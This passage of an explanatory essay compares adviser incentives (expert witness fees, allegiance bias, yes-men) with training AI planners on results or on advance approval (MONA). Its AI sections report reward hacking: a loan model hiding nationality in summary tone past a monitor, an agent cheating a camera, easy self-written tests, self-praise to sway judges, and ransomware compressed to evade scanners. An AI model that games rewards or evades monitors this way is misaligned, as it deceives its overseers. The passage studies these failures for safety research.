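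Large markets have a similar advantage. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, a prediction market settles close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. A trader who can hardly move the published price can hardly use it to influence the event, so he has little reason to forecast inaccurately.

Neither arrangement prevents secret tampering. Suppose two sales managers forecast whether the company will meet its target, and each earns $100 times his score minus the other's. Both know the true chance is 50%. One of them secretly delays enough orders to reduce it to 10% and forecasts 10%, while the other still forecasts 50%. The cheat expects to win $100 × (0.5 − 0.1)² = $16 from his colleague, the same amount he would have gained from this trick under the ordinary Brier contract. If his colleague found out in time and also forecast 10%, the cheat would gain nothing, but the company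 would still probably miss its target.

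## Expert witnesses, who may not be paid by result

An expert witness gives a court a technical opinion, such as whether a surgeon was careless or an offender is dangerous. That opinion can decide the case, so a fee that depended on the verdict would reward the expert for persuading the court, whether or not the opinion was right. American and English courts have mostly ruled out such fees, and the side that calls an expert pays for the expert's time whether it wins or loses.

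An expert witness receives a flat fee for any single case. Over a career, the arrangement works more like process-based pay, because lawyers read his reports, watch him testify and decide whether to hire him again.

### The rule and the reasons for it

The American Bar Association's model rule lets each state decide whether an expert witness may be paid a contingent fee, which depends on the outcome of the case, according to authorities that the State Bar of New Mexico cites. Most states consider such fees improper, according to the rule's official comment, quoted in North Carolina State Bar's *2022 formal ethics opinion 5* (2022). The reason, according to an older code for lawyers reproduced in University of Houston Law Center's *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client*, is that witnesses should be free of financial inducements that might tempt them to testify falsely.

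Under the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*, a lawyer may not get round the ban by hiring an expert through an agency whose own fee depends on the outcome. According to the North Carolina opinion, however, the rule binds lawyers and so doesn't govern a contract that a client has made directly with an insurance adjuster.

English practice is slightly looser. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) "strongly discouraged" fees that depend on the outcome or on what the expert says, but did not forbid them. The guidance relies on a 2002 Court of Appeal judgment, *Factortame (No 8)*. The judges reasoned that a contingency fee gives an otherwise independent expert a large financial interest in the result. They thought this could endanger justice more than a lawyer's "no win, no fee" agreement, because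 experts often give authoritative opinions on the point that decides the case.

The best argument for letting experts be paid by result is access to justice, since a claimant without money may otherwise be unable to hire one. Another judge had said that year that he saw no difference in principle between paying an expert this way and paying a lawyer this way. The Court of Appeal accepted that such fees can help poor claimants, but it would allow them only in "a very rare case indeed".

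The court accepted that an expert with an interest in the outcome can sometimes give evidence. The expert has to disclose the interest, and the judge then decides whether to hear him. The government's experts in *Factortame* were civil servants from another ministry, and nobody suggested excluding them.

Lawyers still ask experts to work for contingency fees. In an article for the Expert Witness Institute, the retired psychiatrist Keith Rix quotes a letter in which solicitors asked experts to go unpaid if the claim failed, and to charge "slightly more" on their other invoices to make up for it. An expert who normally charges £2,000 and expects one claim in ten to fail would need to charge about £2,222 for each of the others. His £2,222 fee would then depend on the outcome of each case. Rix warns that the expert would have to tell the court about the arrangement, and that the other side's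 barrister would be eager to question him about it.

### The same files, scored for opposite sides

Under the English guidance, a test of an expert's independence is whether he would give the same opinion if the other side had sent him the same instructions. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues in effect ran this test on 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013).

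In real cases, opposing experts who assessed the same sex offender with the same instrument had already tended to give scores that suited their own sides. But this could have happened because lawyers pick experts who already lean their way. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that only an experiment could separate the effect of this selection from the effect of being on one side.

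*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which researchers offered experienced clinicians a free two-day workshop on two tests. In return, the clinicians agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of offenders. About three weeks later they came back and spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. The clinicians then scored up to four files from real past cases. Everyone got the same files and the same flat pay of $400.

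One test was the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits with a maximum score of 40, which requires the expert to judge traits such as superficial charm. The other was the Static-99R, which leaves less to judgment. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that on the three main files, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defense's. The usual threshold for danger is 30, so three points can matter. The Static-99R scores differed in the same direction but by less, and significantly for only one of four files, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013).

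The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen prosecution expert will give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

Murrie and Boccaccini's team also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, whereas normal error in the test should produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. Allegiance doesn't explain all of this excess. An average gap of three points and an effect size of 0.85 imply that experts on the same side also disagreed, enough that roughly 12% of pairs would show a six-point gap even if no expert favoured his own side.

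The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored offenders too high, the defence's experts scored them too low, or both. It also tested only one kind of assessment, which the experts made from files without meeting the offender or facing cross-examination. But the experts were assigned to sides at random, so the difference can't be explained by lawyers picking sympathetic experts.

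### What a flat fee leaves in place

The fee can't directly explain the gap, because the experts earned the same whatever score they gave. But they had reason to hope for more work. The lawyer hinted at it, and Morgan (2013), in *Psychology Study Questions Merit Of Expert Testimony In Trials*, confirms that the researchers led them to expect it.

The hope of being hired again can make a flat fee work something like a success fee. Say an expert earns $5,000 for a case, and the lawyer has another case coming up that pays the same. There is a 60% chance she will hire him again if his report helps her and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A helpful report is worth an extra $2,000 to him on average, although this isn't written into any contract and no rule forbids it.

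It is not known whether this is what swayed the experts. The lawyer's short talk may also have made them feel part of a team, or led them to notice the evidence that fitted his side. Boccaccini told Morgan that the researchers could not yet say whether the cause was money or some unconscious process, and that they lacked the funds to find out. An experiment that promised future work to only half the experts on each side would help to answer the question.

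If the process is unconscious, experts can't simply decide to resist it. When the researchers revealed the results, the experts agreed that bias existed but thought it affected other people. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

Some experts also choose sides before anyone pays them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty existed. About 68% would take a death penalty case whether the defence, the prosecution or the court hired them, and 20% would take none. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, while nobody would do the reverse. That 9% opposed the death penalty more strongly than the others.

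Selection by lawyers could matter more than allegiance. In England, advice that a party obtains before a case starts and doesn't plan to use in court is likely to stay confidential. If each side consults two unbiased experts and calls only the more helpful one, the opposing experts' opinions will differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, which is more than the largest effect in the experiment.

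### Later experiments

Attempts to reproduce the allegiance effect have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reviews several. Two Canadian studies of real cases found a similar pattern in PCL-R scores, though such studies can't separate allegiance from selection. In the laboratory, Sauerland and co-authors shifted people's assessments of a witness by sending them letters from the defence or the prosecution. Arbiyah and co-authors used the same letters and found no effect.

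In Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment, 159 people in Germany judged whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. All had some training in such assessments, but more than half were students. Each learned from a letter and a phone summary that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups rated the allegation's credibility at about 20, 27 and 28 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 100. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

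Those working for the defence picked out more points against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer. The difference was small but significant. The letters also argued each side's case, so it may have come from what people read first rather than from who had hired them.

The weaker result is consistent with the American one. Otzipka and Volbert paid people €5 or €7 for an online task that could not affect their careers and involved no meeting with a lawyer. If the prospect of future work or personal contact causes much of the bias, we would expect roughly this result. But we would also expect it if the true effect were smaller than Murrie and Boccaccini's team found.

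### Telling the client what she already thinks

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a client can create a similar bias even if she favours no side. She wants her adviser to work to find the truth, but she can't observe it herself, so she judges his report by comparing it with her own opinion.

Imagine a client deciding whether a supplier is honest, with the odds even. Her own hunch is right 70% of the time. If the adviser investigates, his finding will be right 80% of the time, and his errors have nothing to do with hers. She pays him a bonus if his report matches her hunch. An honest investigator will match it with probability

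0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%,

because the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. An adviser who guesses will match it only 50% of the time. The bonus therefore gives him a reason to investigate, even though the client never learns the truth.

The scheme fails if he has some idea of what she thinks. Suppose office gossip correctly identifies her hunch 75% of the time. He does better to follow the gossip whenever his investigation contradicts it, since 75% is more than 62%. The investigation therefore never changes what he says, so he won't carry one out.

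The client can also end up overconfident. Her opinion is right 70% of the time, and the adviser has only repeated it. But if she believes he investigated, she will calculate from his agreement that the opinion is 90% likely to be right.

A flat fee removes a worker's reason to flatter the manager, but also the reason to investigate. Prendergast concluded that a firm may still do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. He also expected firms where workers flatter their managers to make more decisions at the top, since a manager gains little by consulting people who repeat her views.

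Courts that insist on flat fees face the same trade-off, and they use penalties to keep experts careful. Under the English guidance, an expert owes reasonable skill and care to whoever instructs him. A judge can cut his fee or reject his report, and a client can sue him for negligence. These penalties deter obvious carelessness better than they deter an opinion tilted slightly in the client's favour.

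### Watching the advice and watching the result

An adviser may conform even if the client has no opinion of her own. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an adviser who cares only about looking able, because that is what will get him hired again. Holmström had proved that extra information about an adviser never hurts a client who can write it into the adviser's contract. Prat's client can't do this, and the extra information she sees can make his advice worse.

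In Prat's example, a company must choose each year whether to expand. Expanding is right in half of all years. Half of advisers are able and half are weak, and an adviser doesn't know which he is. An able adviser's research is always right in a good year for expanding, but only half the time in a bad one. A weak adviser's research is right half the time in any year.

If the adviser follows his research, he is right 62.5% of the time. Suppose the client sees only whether the year's decision worked out. Success raises her estimate of the chance that he is able from 50% to 60%, and failure lowers it to 33%. He wants to succeed, so he follows his research.

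Now suppose she also sees what he recommended. If she expects him to follow his research, she will judge him like this:

| Recommendation | Kind of year | Client's estimate that he is able |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | Good | 67% |
| Expand | Bad | 50% |
| Hold back | Good | 0% |
| Hold back | Bad | 50% |

Recommending "expand" makes him look at least as able as recommending "hold back", however the year turns out. When his research favors holding back, the year still has a one-in-three chance of being good. Honest advice then gives him an average reputation of 33%, while recommending expansion gives him 56%. So he would always recommend expansion, and the client would soon stop believing that his advice reflected any research. The advice she gets is right half the time, and she can't tell an able adviser from a weak one.

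This happens only when one recommendation makes an adviser look much more able than the other recommendation would. If able advisers recognised bad years at least 75% of the time, advisers would still give honest advice, and seeing the recommendation would help the client judge who was able.

Prat also considered clients who don't always see the result. Only the fear of being proved wrong keeps the adviser honest, so watching his recommendations becomes riskier for the client the less often she sees results. Expert witnesses are close to the worst case, because the lawyer who might rehire an expert sees his whole report but seldom learns whether the offender was really dangerous or the surgeon careless.

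One remedy is to delay disclosure. Prat notes that Sweden, despite its strong freedom of information law, keeps the papers behind a public decision secret until officials have carried it out. He also cites a 1992 finding that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds at investing in shares, although professionals watched pension fund managers closely and discussed strategy with them. That fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

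Foster and Young showed that investors need to see a fund's positions to catch a manager who is faking skill, but Prat's model suggests that a manager whose positions are visible may choose the ones that look clever. An investor could have an outside auditor check the positions for hidden risks and tell her only whether they pass.

Seeing results can also hurt the client when one kind of mistake is much worse for her than the other, as Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency*. For example, an engineer who thinks a dam has a 10% chance of failing will most likely look right if he calls it safe, but the people living below it would rather he recommended emptying it.

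### Safeguards for judged advice

English courts try to remove the payer's influence by having both sides share an expert. The guidance recommends a single joint expert wherever possible, and this is already normal in smaller cases. Both sides are liable for the expert's fee and receive the report at the same time, and the expert may not meet one side alone unless the other agrees. An expert who wants more work still has to please lawyers, but can't do it by favouring one side.

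There is little evidence that neutral appointment improves experts' opinions. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, people working for the court did not differ significantly from those working for either side. Courts can also only appoint experts who are willing to serve, and Neal found that psychologists who refused all death penalty cases opposed the penalty more than those who would accept them from anyone. Independence does not guarantee quality either. The Expert Witness Institute mentions a case in which all the parties agreed that a court-appointed expert's report was fundamentally flawed.

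A single expert also leaves nobody to spot his mistakes. When each side has its own expert, English judges can order the two to meet and list what they agree and disagree about. Lawyers may not instruct them to avoid agreement. Since 2013 judges have also been able to question opposing experts together, known as "hot-tubbing". This exposes disagreements, but a judge who picks the midpoint between two estimates is assuming that both experts are equally biased towards their own sides.

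Adding more experts on the same side doesn't reduce bias. Averaging ten prosecution experts would cancel out most of their individual errors, but in Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment their average would still be about three points above that of ten defence experts. A client who uses several judges needs judges who have different interests or no stake in the result.

Blind review, in which the expert isn't told which side hired him, addresses the problem more directly. The experts in that experiment differed only in whom they believed they were working for, so hiding this from them would have removed the gap. In a real case, the lawyer's questions may reveal which side she represents. She could also commission several blind reports and use only the one that helped her most. To prevent that, she would have to choose one expert in advance and disclose whatever he wrote.

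A client can also hide her own opinion. In the supplier example, the adviser goes back to reporting his findings when the gossip is right less than 62% of the time. Patil and colleagues' review is consistent with this: most of the people who did well when they had to justify their methods didn't know what their evaluator wanted to hear.

Asking experts to weigh the evidence more carefully has been less successful. Otzipka and Volbert asked half their participants to list the evidence in a grid and test it against three explanations, a method designed for intelligence analysts. The method had no significant effect on their ratings or on which evidence they stressed. Sauerland and co-authors asked people to consider evidence on both sides, which didn't help either. A test that leaves less to judgment may help more, as the smaller gap on the Static-99R suggests, but it can only measure what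 its designers thought to include.

The remaining option is to stop the payer from choosing who gets the next job. If a court assigned cases by rota, the helpful report that was worth an extra $2,000 would be worth nothing extra. But a careful report would earn the expert no more work than a mediocre one, so someone independent of both sides would have to check the reports and remove careless experts from the rota. That reviewer needs to know enough to recognise careful work, and must not judge experts by how persuasive they are, since the most persuasive group in the forecasting tournament was the least accurate.

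## AI planners trained on results or on approval given in advance

A developer who trains an AI system to write plans faces much the same choice as a client who hires an adviser. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The developer can base the reward on a plan's results or on advance approval from an overseer, who may be a person or another model. The experiments below are evidence about training, not about pay or accountability, because nobody in them earns a fee or has to justify a decision.

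### Two meanings of "process-based"

AI researchers often use "process supervision" to mean marking a solution step by step. Uesato and co-authors (2022) did this with maths problems, and Lightman and co-authors (2023) built on that work. The grader marks each line of the working as well as the final answer, so the model gets more precise feedback about where it went wrong.

Step-by-step marking can still depend on results. A developer can base a step's mark on how often solutions containing it succeeded, and ordinary training also credits each step with the rewards that come after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that a model trained this way learns to follow a process that looks good and also scores well at the end, which can include strategies its developers would reject if they noticed them.

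Training an AI planner on advance approval is the counterpart of process-based pay. An overseer rates a proposed step before anyone sees its consequences, and nobody revises the rating later. In the same way, the hotel owner's engineer approves the energy adviser's fee before the winter bills arrive.

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned advance approval into a training method they called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They trace the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote about "approval-directed agents" in 2014.

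### How MONA works

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want, and no single step would have been enough. It trains a planner as follows:

1. The planner takes or proposes one step.
2. The overseer rates how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
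3. The algorithm adds this rating to any reward the step earned immediately, and trains the planner on that sum alone.
4. The planner moves on to the next step, whose reward has no effect on how the algorithm treats the earlier one.

If r is the immediate reward for a step and a is the overseer's approval, ordinary training makes a step more likely when it raises

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

the total over all the steps still to come. MONA considers only r₁ + a₁ at the first step, r₂ + a₂ at the second, and so on.

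Suppose the hotel owner lets an AI planner run her heating. The planner first decides where to put the thermometer and then controls the boiler, earning up to ten points for a warm reading and a low gas bill. If it puts the thermometer in a cupboard next to the boiler, the reading will be warm even when the guests are cold.

| Where the planner puts the thermometer | Owner's approval of that step | Reward for running the boiler | Total |
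|---|---|---|---|
| In a bedroom | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Next to the boiler | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Ordinary training on these rewards favours the cupboard, because 15 is more than 12. MONA favours the bedroom, because it compares only the first-step values, 8 and 5. The owner doesn't have to spot the trick, as long as the cupboard doesn't look like a better place for a thermometer.

If the planner could persuade the overseer to rate the cupboard at 9, MONA would favour the cupboard too. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking, and MONA does not prevent it. They proved that at each step a planner trained with MONA can gain by influencing its current reward and approval, but not later ones. It therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. They consider this a smaller problem because a single step is easier to judge than a long plan and can do less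 damage, provided the developer keeps the steps small.

A planner trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, because the overseer can approve the first steps of any plan she understands. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if she rates each step by how well an expert would do from there, a planner that always takes the best-rated step does at least as well as the expert. If her ratings instead reflect the best possible way to finish the task, the planner finds the best possible plan.

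The MONA paper does not prove that its method rules out reward hacks that take many steps. The first step of a harmful plan might happen to look good to the overseer, and the planner could then find the rest by chance.

### Three tasks where cheating pays

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks they had designed to reward cheating. In the main comparison, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

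In the first task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program was rewarded mainly for passing Gemini's own tests, and this counted ten times as much as the rating. The easiest way to get a high total reward was to write tests that almost any program would pass. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini, which was already good at such problems, that it was a bad programmer.

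In the second task, the same kind of model reviewed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

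The third task was a simple game on a grid, in which the planner had to push a box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the game when a box went in. Each box was worth one point, and each move took away a hundredth of a point. The planner could score twice by pushing a box in front of the camera.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the exact rates for the game in the table below, which come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

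| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and program | Easy tests, and programs that did badly on independent tests | Lower score on its own tests, but better programs |
| Loan decisions | Nearly perfect score, achieved by using nationality | About 70%, without using nationality |
| Box and camera | Cheated in 91.5% of games, played as intended in 7.7% | Cheated in 0%, played as intended in 99.9% |

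The loan model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The correct answer in the data was to accept her, and the summary described her finances favourably. When Farquhar and colleagues changed "Welsh" to "English", which made rejection the correct answer, the summary described her as having hardly any money to spare. The monitor almost never flagged the summaries. It isn't clear that the penalty taught the model to hide nationality, because earlier safety training may already have made the model less likely to mention it.

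MONA's lower scores on the first two tasks were not a real loss, because its programs worked better and the 30 points it missed on the loans came entirely from information the model wasn't supposed to use. A client who saw only the measured reward would still have preferred the planners that cheated.

These results show that the method works when the overseer can follow everything that matters. The language models had only two steps in which to cheat, and Farquhar and colleagues made the cheating easy to find. They also tried more realistic settings, but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models at the time.

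### Approval that depends on results

Some ways of producing an approval rating make it depend on results again. Farquhar and colleagues tried one on the loan task. They gave the first model's summary to a second model that was no longer learning, had the second model decide on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval rating for the summary. The first model soon learned to convey the applicant's nationality to the second through the tone of the summary, even though training was still short-sighted.

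A prediction market could cause the same problem. An overseer who can't judge a summary herself might ask traders how well the loan decision will score. If they notice the hidden clue, they will correctly predict a high score, and she will approve the summary without knowing why it will score well. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to hiring a better-informed adviser, where the overseer would again have the problem of getting good advice from him. An overseer can safely use forecasts, long investigations or the planner's own explanation, but she should ask whether the step itself makes sense, not only whether it will score well.

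The overseer may also rate steps badly. In the box game, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to accurate ratings. With large errors, the fully short-sighted planner was less reliable. Letting it look a few steps ahead restored its performance, but looking too far ahead brought back the cheating. A developer with a mediocre overseer may therefore want the planner to learn from results a few steps ahead, but will have to guess how many steps are safe.

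Heath tried to replace the accurate ratings with learned ones. He trained two simple statistical models, one to predict whether a game would go as intended and the other to predict whether the planner would cheat, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The planner in his best run never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. A planner that usually fails to push a box into a hole has little chance of doing it twice. Heath points this out and adds that longer training could have produced either competence or cheating. His 91.5% and 0% figures confirm what the original data contain, but he didn't repeat the full training.

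### Would such a planner be good enough to use?

Ordinary training will nearly always earn more of the measured reward than MONA, because it maximises that reward. A developer most needs to know how many good plans she gives up by using MONA. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would have marked it down, so MONA would probably never have taught AlphaGo to play it.

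In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rules out MONA mainly because he doubts that it can produce a capable enough system.

An overseer could hold a planner back because, by the fiftieth step of a project, the planner may have learned a great deal that she hasn't. If it proposes asking the boiler's manufacturer about a particular valve, she may be unable to tell whether this is the most useful question or one of many that sound equally sensible. MONA gives the planner no reason to prefer the useful question unless she can tell the difference. She could learn enough to judge, but on some projects that would mean redoing most of the work.

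Steps meant to gather information are especially hard to rate because their value depends on what the planner doesn't know, which an overseer can't easily check. She can reward questions that seem likely to help, but the planner would then learn to make its questions seem helpful, as a human adviser would.

A reader commenting on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post *MONA* raised a similar worry, that a planner for everyday computer tasks would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. The reply was that the overseer's mistakes would make the planner inefficient but not useless. If she approves a click on the wrong link while booking a restaurant, she can see the mistake and approve going back. The reply also recommended showing her the immediate result of each step in such cases, and letting each step contain perhaps a hundred clicks.

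This answer works for booking a table, where anyone can recognise progress, but it doesn't address the objection about work the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues think this limitation is worth accepting for systems far more capable than people, because an overseer who can't tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one shouldn't train a planner to produce either.

They also argue that the usual alternative, catching bad behaviour and penalising it, can make matters worse. They imagine a system trained to earn money that starts sending out ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. If the developer penalises the system whenever a scanner detects the ransomware, ordinary training may teach it to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't teach this, because compressing the code doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer.

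Byrnes and Rohin Shah, one of MONA's authors, also disagreed about how dangerous ordinary training is. Shah argued that it should encourage a bid for power only if the bid earns reward within the period that training covers, and that this period was still short. Byrnes replied that people make plans far longer than anything they have been rewarded for, citing his ten-year-old son's 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected the rewarded period to grow to a year or even ten, because many valuable tasks don't divide easily into short ones. If so, MONA would sacrifice more performance just as ordinary training became more dangerous.

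Byrnes does credit something close to MONA with making current chatbots safer. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies, which gives the chatbots little incentive to plan beyond the reply. So advance approval is already practical when the whole task is one answer that a person can read.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, which they thought developers could monitor and correct more easily. That advice now looks weaker. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing programs that contain the answers to the tests, or playing down problems with their work. But MONA wouldn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing the answers into a program.

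### Grading the steps of longer tasks

Farquhar and colleagues moved on to other work and invited others to test MONA in more realistic settings. The later experiments described here tested step-by-step grading of language-model agents. This method shares one of MONA's weaknesses, which is that it relies on a judge to rate unfinished work.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit video, using software tools to gather evidence before producing a result. One group was rewarded only for the result, while another was also rewarded for individual steps, which a judge graded. Partway through training, the second group's results began to get worse while its step grades kept rising. By the end, 44.1% of its attempts ran out of room before the agent delivered anything, compared with 0.3% in the first group. The agents kept looking for evidence without reaching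 a decision, much as an energy adviser paid too much for taking measurements might never write the report.

Gradually reducing the weight of the step grades to zero fixed most of this. On three types of task, the agents then scored 0.568 on average, about the same as agents trained on results alone (0.559). On a fourth, which required precise cuts, they improved by 0.141, compared with 0.050. The judge's advice was useful early on, when the agents seldom succeeded and so learned little from results. A developer who uses MONA because she distrusts the measured result can't use this remedy. She would need an overseer who recognises when to stop researching.

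Authors can also sway judges by praising their own work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A second model judged the predictions, and the first learned to get higher rewards by praising its own answers. The developers made part of the reward depend on a fixed rule that checked correctness, and they separated each prediction from any surrounding text before it was judged. The rule serves the same purpose as paying an adviser partly for results, because praise doesn't affect the check.

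### Language models trained to forecast

Results make a much better training reward for forecasts than for plans, for the same reasons that they suit human forecasters.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, and later added 100,000 computer-generated questions. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was minus the Brier loss. They tested it on 1,265 later questions, taking care that no headline gave away the answer. On the scale used here, lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

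| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's price at the time | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The calibration error is the typical gap between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. Training improved both measures and closed about two-fifths of the gap in accuracy between the model and the market. In a simulation with one small bet on every question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. The model's forecasts therefore seem to have contained some information missing from the market price, although a simulation can't show whether anyone could have made those trades.

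Early versions failed badly, for a reason that the theory of scoring rules explains. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, collects several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the differences by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model gives two answers, 90% and 100%. Under the Brier score, the honest answer loses 0.09 on average and the other loses 0.10, so honesty does slightly better. But with two answers, the division always turns the better reward into +1 and the worse into −1. The answer of 100% scores better whenever the event happens, so it gets +1 nine times out of ten.

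The division turns a proper score into a contest for first place, which encourages the same exaggeration. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, which used four answers to each question, 39.3% of forecasts from the standard algorithm were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. One response described it as extremely unlikely that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and gave a probability of zero. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, although the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched into Chinese.

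A proper scoring rule is therefore not enough if the training algorithm changes the reward before using it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts to the extremes, and suggests stopping training early. It treats extreme forecasts as a likely sign that the model has stopped researching the question properly.

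Many language models learn from a simpler reward, one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this is not a proper scoring rule for confidence, and predicts that models trained on it will be overconfident. A model that is 60% sure of an answer gets the same reward whether it reports 60% confidence or 100%.

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the point for a right answer. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

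1 − (1 − q)² if it is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

The point for being right removes the model's incentive to choose a wrong answer just because its failure is easy to predict. If an answer has a chance p of being right, a model that reports p honestly earns p² on average, as an adviser does under the share contract, so an answer more likely to be right always earns more on average. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), adding a Brier score to a reward for correct answers has improved accuracy and calibration in practice.

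Newer systems search for their own information and forecast repeatedly. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on questions about future events and rewards them with the negative Brier loss once the answers are known. Their accuracy generally improved with each day of training. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds up an agent's scores over a series of forecast dates. It proves that the agent still does best by forecasting honestly, as long as honest forecasts can also meet the format rules that affect its reward.

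According to the survey, one such method had not yet been tried with real money or in tournaments against experts. These experiments also leave out forecasters who can change the event they are forecasting. A language model that many people consult, or that can act on its forecasts, would have the same incentive as the sales director to make the result predictable.

### No wage, no fear of risk and no career

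A model has no savings to lose and cannot turn down the job, so the limited liability that made careful advice expensive in the worked example at the start is no longer a problem. A developer can subtract points for failure as easily as she adds them for success, so she can give a planner an equal share in gains and losses, which the share theorem requires and few human advisers could afford.

The developer still needs more data when results are noisy. The number of trials needed to tell careful work from careless work depends on the chance variation divided by the square of the gap in how often the two earn the reward. With the figures from the worked example, training on results would need about 55 times as many trials as training on the judge's verdict. That matters little if a trial takes a second on a computer, but a great deal if it means waiting for next winter's heating bill. Using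 a planner that needs no wage also doesn't help the developer measure damp walls or unhappy guests.

Standard training maximises the average reward, so it gives a model no reason to move its forecasts towards 50% for safety, as a cautious person would. Nor does the developer have to compensate the model for bearing risk. But the algorithm can introduce its own distortion, as the trouble with GRPO shows. Fear of loss also sometimes protects clients. For example, a fund manager who could fake a good record by risking a rare disaster won't put up a large deposit that the disaster would wipe out. Training won't produce the same caution in a model unless the developer includes the disaster in the reward.

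A model also has no other clients to please, no shares in a vaccine company and, unlike an expert witness, no interest in being hired again. But it can still learn to flatter. If a rater prefers answers that match her own opinion, training makes those answers more common, even if the model doesn't hope to gain anything by agreeing. Farquhar and colleagues give this as an example of a problem that MONA can't solve.

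Misconduct is harder to deter in a model than in a human adviser, because a model has no career and so no licence, reputation or freedom to lose. But a developer can remove an incentive that no employer can. An adviser paid for each approved report still knows that he will meet the client next month, and can use today's report to prepare for that meeting. MONA removes the training reward for this kind of preparation.

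### Behaviour that training selects

A fee gives a person a reason to act, but the person decides how to respond. Training changes the model itself, making whatever behaviour happened to earn a reward more likely. The behaviour continues after the rewards stop, so there is no need to keep giving them, but faults learned in training continue too. A fund manager may stop gambling when his bonus ends, whereas a model that has learned to write easy tests may go on writing them for customers.

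A model can also game a reward without intending to. Reinforcement learning treats every score as feedback, so a model can learn to score well on a faulty measure, just as human forecasters can. A developer therefore can't rely on choosing a planner with good character and leaving it unsupervised. The planner may start with something like good character, since models pick up many decent habits from human writing, but Byrnes argues that further training on results gradually erodes those habits.

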